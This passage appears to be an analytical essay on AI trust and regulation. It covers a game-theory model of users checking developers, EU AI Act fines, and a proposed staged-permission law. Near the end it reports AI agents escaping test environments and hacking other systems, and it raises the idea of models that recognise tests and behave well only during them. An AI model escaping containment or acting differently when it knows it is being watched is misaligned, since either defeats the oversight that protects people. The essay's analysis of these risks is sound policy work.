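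Amugongo and colleagues want developers to work from the design stage onwards with the communities that will use a system. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become who they are through their relationships with others, and apply it to AI in healthcare and education.

They are right that passing an audit does not make people trust a system, but they go too far in denying that meeting standards can make a system trustworthy. If a rule leads a developer to fix software that misses tumours, the software becomes more competent whether or not any patient trusts it more.

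A defender of certification can also reply that few users can judge AI for themselves. A patient cannot tell from her own scan whether the software misses one tumour in 50 or one in 500. By the rule of three, it would take about 1,500 tumours without a miss to show that the rate is below one in 500, and a regulator can gather that many cases while a patient cannot. Long meetings with the developer would not give her this evidence, but they could reveal that the developer tested the software only on patients unlike her, or that the software explains results in a language she reads badly. Auditors could miss such problems if nobody had told them what to look for.

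### A model of trust, checking and penalties

If most users can't check a system, perhaps a few who can are enough. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a model of repeated interactions between users and developers. Developers either pay extra to make safe AI or make unsafe AI and risk a penalty. The paper defines trust as checking less often, which researchers can observe, but people may check less without trusting more, as with Claude Code.

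Users follow one of five strategies:

| Strategy | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Always use | Uses the AI every time and never checks it |
| Never use | Avoids the AI |
| Tit for tat | Tries the AI, checks every round, and keeps using it only if the developer was safe in the round before |
| Trust after a good record | Starts with tit for tat, but after enough safe rounds in a row always uses the AI and checks only occasionally, unless a check reveals a problem |
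| Distrust after a bad record | Starts with tit for tat, but after enough unsafe rounds in a row stops using the AI and checks only occasionally, unless a check shows that it has become safe |

Suppose each check costs ε. Over r rounds with a safe developer, a user who trusts after a good record checks each of the first θ rounds and then checks with probability p. Her average cost per round is

ε × [θ + (r − θ)p] / r

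If she checks each of the first 10 rounds and then one in ten, she makes 10 + 9 = 19 checks on average over 100 rounds, which is 19 per cent of the number she would make by checking every round. Over 20 rounds, she would make 11 checks on average, or 55 per cent. Trust therefore saves her a much smaller share of the checking if a new version of the AI makes her start again every 20 rounds.

Checking less also gives a developer time to cheat. If it turned unsafe once the user was checking only 10 per cent of rounds, it would have a 35 per cent chance of getting through the next ten unchecked (0.9¹⁰). The model leaves this out because it treats each developer as either safe or unsafe for the whole relationship, so no developer can behave well until users check less and then turn unsafe.

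Over time, users and developers copy whichever strategies pay best. Bashir and colleagues find three outcomes that can last:

- Users avoid AI, and developers make it unsafe. This can last if unsafe AI does users more harm than good.
- Users widely adopt unsafe AI. This can last if unsafe AI is still of some use to them and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Users widely adopt safe AI. This can last if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

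A large penalty does not guarantee that AI will be safe and widely used. If nobody uses AI, a developer who pays for safety wins no customers, and a user who tries AI is likely to get an unsafe system. Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe, widely used AI needs both penalties above the cost of safety and users who can still check at least occasionally.

Some of their own simulations suggest that easy checking can make up for a weak penalty. In these simulations, a developer earns 4 each time someone uses its AI, safety costs 0.5, and the penalty is only 0.1. A safe developer therefore makes 3.5 per user each round. An unsafe one makes 3.9 from a user who never checks, but a user who checks leaves after the first round, which brings the average over ten rounds down to 0.39. If everyone at least tries the AI, safety is more profitable as long as more than about 11 per cent of users check,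 and their checking also protects the users who don't.

However, each user would rather leave the checking to someone else. In the simulations, when checking reduced a user's payoff only slightly, developers began building safe systems and kept doing so. When each check reduced the payoff by 0.5, an eighth of what a safe system was worth to the user, safety rose and fell in cycles. When each check reduced it by 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and users then gave up on AI. Safety survived larger reductions when simulated users learned by trial and error instead of copying each other, because more of them kept checking.

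The model also assumes that a check always shows whether a system is safe, which nobody can promise for current AI. But the model partly addresses the worry about users who cannot judge AI. A small number of capable checkers may be enough, provided that developers lose business or pay a penalty when the checkers find a problem. Published audits and evaluators inside AI companies could make checking easier for everyone else.

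### The European Union's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has given the European Commission powers of both kinds. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers. As The Next Web reported that month, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Whether a fine exceeds the cost of safety work depends on the chance of being caught. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. If it has a one in ten chance of paying that, the expected cost is €60 million, so the fine alone would not justify safety work that costs more. Losing access to the European market could cost far more than the fine. If a fifth of the developer's sales were there, it would lose €4 billion a year in sales.

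These powers may soon be tested. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the law exempts such testing as research. The Commission also has to avoid giving companies a reason to hide incidents, which it would do if it punished reported incidents as heavily as hidden ones.

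### Permission in stages

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law for the leading AI developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

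The plan resembles gradualism, except that a government would help decide when the stakes may rise. Two or three months of testing could reveal many common failures, but would reveal much less about a model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. The worry is reasonable, because large companies can afford assessments that might ruin a small rival. But the waiting period would apply mainly to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

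Other critics distrust Anthropic itself. A statement that the Center for AI Safety organised in November accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also point out that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. This is a good reason not to rely on its promises, and it is also an argument for a law, which Anthropic could not drop on its own.

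Deciding when a model is "much stronger" than the last one is harder. OpenAI's leaders, who proposed their own limits on AI capability in late November, suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Any fixed threshold encourages the same behaviour as the medical company's quota, because a developer that would have to wait 90 days after crossing it has a strong reason to make its model score just below it.
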